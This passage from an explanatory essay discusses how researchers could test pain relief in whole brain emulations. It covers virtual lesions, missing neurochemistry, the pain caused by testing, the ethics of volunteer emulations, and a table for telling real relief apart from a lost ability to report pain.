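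Pausing an emulation isn't enough to end its pain, because it would restart in the same state. Researchers would have to correct that state or return the emulation to an earlier one. Returning it to an earlier state erases the memory of the pain, but the pain has still happened. If a monitor took two seconds to detect each pain, and this happened 1,000 times a day, the emulation would spend about 33 minutes a day in pain that it couldn't remember.

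### What virtual lesions add

Virtual lesions are exact and reversible, and researchers can combine them. Recording every neuron would help them choose which combinations to try. If an emulation still reported pain after a lesion, they could see which neurons still responded to the injury and test those next.

Researchers could also start every run from the same saved state, which would make comparisons much cleaner than in patients. Suppose an emulation rates a pinch at 7 out of 10 and no pinch at 0, but after a lesion, it rates both at 3. The pinch now adds nothing to the rating, though researchers who tested only the pinch could mistake the drop from 7 to 3 for partial relief. The lesion may have replaced a brief pain with a constant one, or it may have damaged the emulation's ability to use the scale. Asking the emulation to rate the brightness of several lights would help to tell these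 apart.

The runs could still differ if the model included random events, which modeling real neurons seems to require. Researchers would have to use the same random numbers in each run or average over many runs.

### What the model might leave out

All this assumes that the emulation produces pain as the original brain does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* explains that even a perfect scan of a brain is useless without the rules for how its neurons compute and change. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation must include individual molecules.

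Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025), a workshop talk, argues that biological processes beyond the usual electrical activity of neurons could noticeably affect experience, over timescales from milliseconds to years. Pain relief from the body's own opioids is an example.

An emulation that lacked this chemistry could feel more pain than the original, or less. If it felt none, every lesion would appear to stop pain. The researchers might then add the missing chemistry to a later version and find that it felt pain despite the lesion.

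Keeping the emulation's connections constant would stop the neurons above a block from gradually reorganising and causing pain. But it would also stop the emulation from learning, so researchers couldn't use learned avoidance as a sign of pain.

If the emulation's connections can change, a block that worked on the first day might fail later. The burning pain that sometimes follows a cordotomy can take about two years to appear. If the emulation ran 100 times faster than a brain, researchers could simulate two years in just over a week. But the emulation would still go through two years, and might be in pain for part of that time.

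### Pain caused by testing

Testing whether a block works requires applying a stimulus that would otherwise hurt. If a block worked in 300 varied tests, researchers could be about 95% confident that it would fail less than 1% of the time. Repeating one saved run 300 times would give less assurance, because it would test only one situation.

Those 300 tests would be painless if the block worked. Most of the pain would come from the search for a working block, because each failed attempt could cause another painful burn. Researchers would also need to run some tests without the block to confirm that the stimulus hurt. Restoring the emulation afterwards would remove its memory of the pain, but burning a thousand copies once each would still cause a thousand painful burns.

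A block at the nerves has the large advantage that researchers could test it before connecting the brain. They could run only the simulated nerves and spinal cord and check that no injury signal got through. They couldn't test a lesion in the amygdala this way, because its effect on unpleasantness depends on the rest of the brain.

A human emulation might volunteer for painful tests. Sandberg told Live Science that it is an open question whether this would be moral if a backup later replaced the copy that suffered, and that current views on self-experimentation rule it out. The volunteer would also have to understand the risks, and a mouse can't volunteer.

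### Telling relief from silence

Suppose researchers silence some of an emulation's neurons and pinch its hand, and it says nothing hurts. To find out whether it has only lost the ability to report pain, they could test whether it learns to avoid the place where they pinched it. They could also check whether activity that used to rise with its pain still rises in the neurons they didn't silence.

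Each test needs a control. The emulation should still be able to describe a loud noise and learn to avoid a place where something else bad happens, such as losing money. The neurons used for the internal measure should still respond normally to other things. If it passes these controls, the possible results point to different explanations:

| Reports pain | Learns to avoid the pinch | Internal measure rises | Likely explanation |
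|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The pain has probably gone, unless the lesion cut off all three measures from it |
| No | No | Yes | Either pain that affects neither speech nor learning, or a signal that no longer hurts |
| No | Yes | Yes | Probably pain that the emulation can't report |
| No | Yes | No | Either learning without felt pain, or pain that the internal measure misses |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Pain that the emulation doesn't mind or can't learn from |
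| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | The pain continues |

Software would allow a further test of the unclear cases. While the neurons were silent, researchers could pinch the emulation and play a tone at the same moment. They could then switch the neurons back on, leave everything else unchanged and ask the emulation what had happened. If it remembered the tone and described the pinch as harmless pressure, it had probably felt no pain. If it remembered being in agony but unable to say so, it had lost only the ability to report pain. If it remembered neither the pinch nor the tone, the researchers would learn nothing. A lesion that prevented only memories of pain could still mislead them, but few lesions are likely to be that selective.

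An emulated mouse can't describe its memories, but it could press a lever that blocked all injury signals from its body for a minute. If it pressed the lever only when it had an injured paw, the injury would probably still be bothering it. If a lesion made it stop pressing, the result would be less clear, because the mouse might have lost the reward of relief rather than the pain.

*The Mousing Problem* (2026) argues that emulation turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into one of measurement. Researchers could measure whether activity that used to accompany pain had stopped. But they would have identified that activity from reports or behaviour, so measuring it might miss a pain that affected neither, such as one felt only in the brainstem. The other tests wouldn't detect such a pain either.

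Sandberg thinks that asking a human emulation whether it is in pain would give philosophically relevant information. AMP's argument gives a reason to trust an intact emulation's answer. A lesioned emulation no longer matches a normal human. AMP's proposers suggest extending the argument to some people who aren't normal in this sense but whose experiences we can still learn about, such as those taking opioids.

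That would favour interventions that real people have experienced. After a cordotomy, some patients can confirm that a pin pushed through the skin doesn't hurt, but nobody can describe losing a selected set of neurons in the amygdala. If an emulation didn't complain of pain after that lesion, it would be much weaker evidence of relief.
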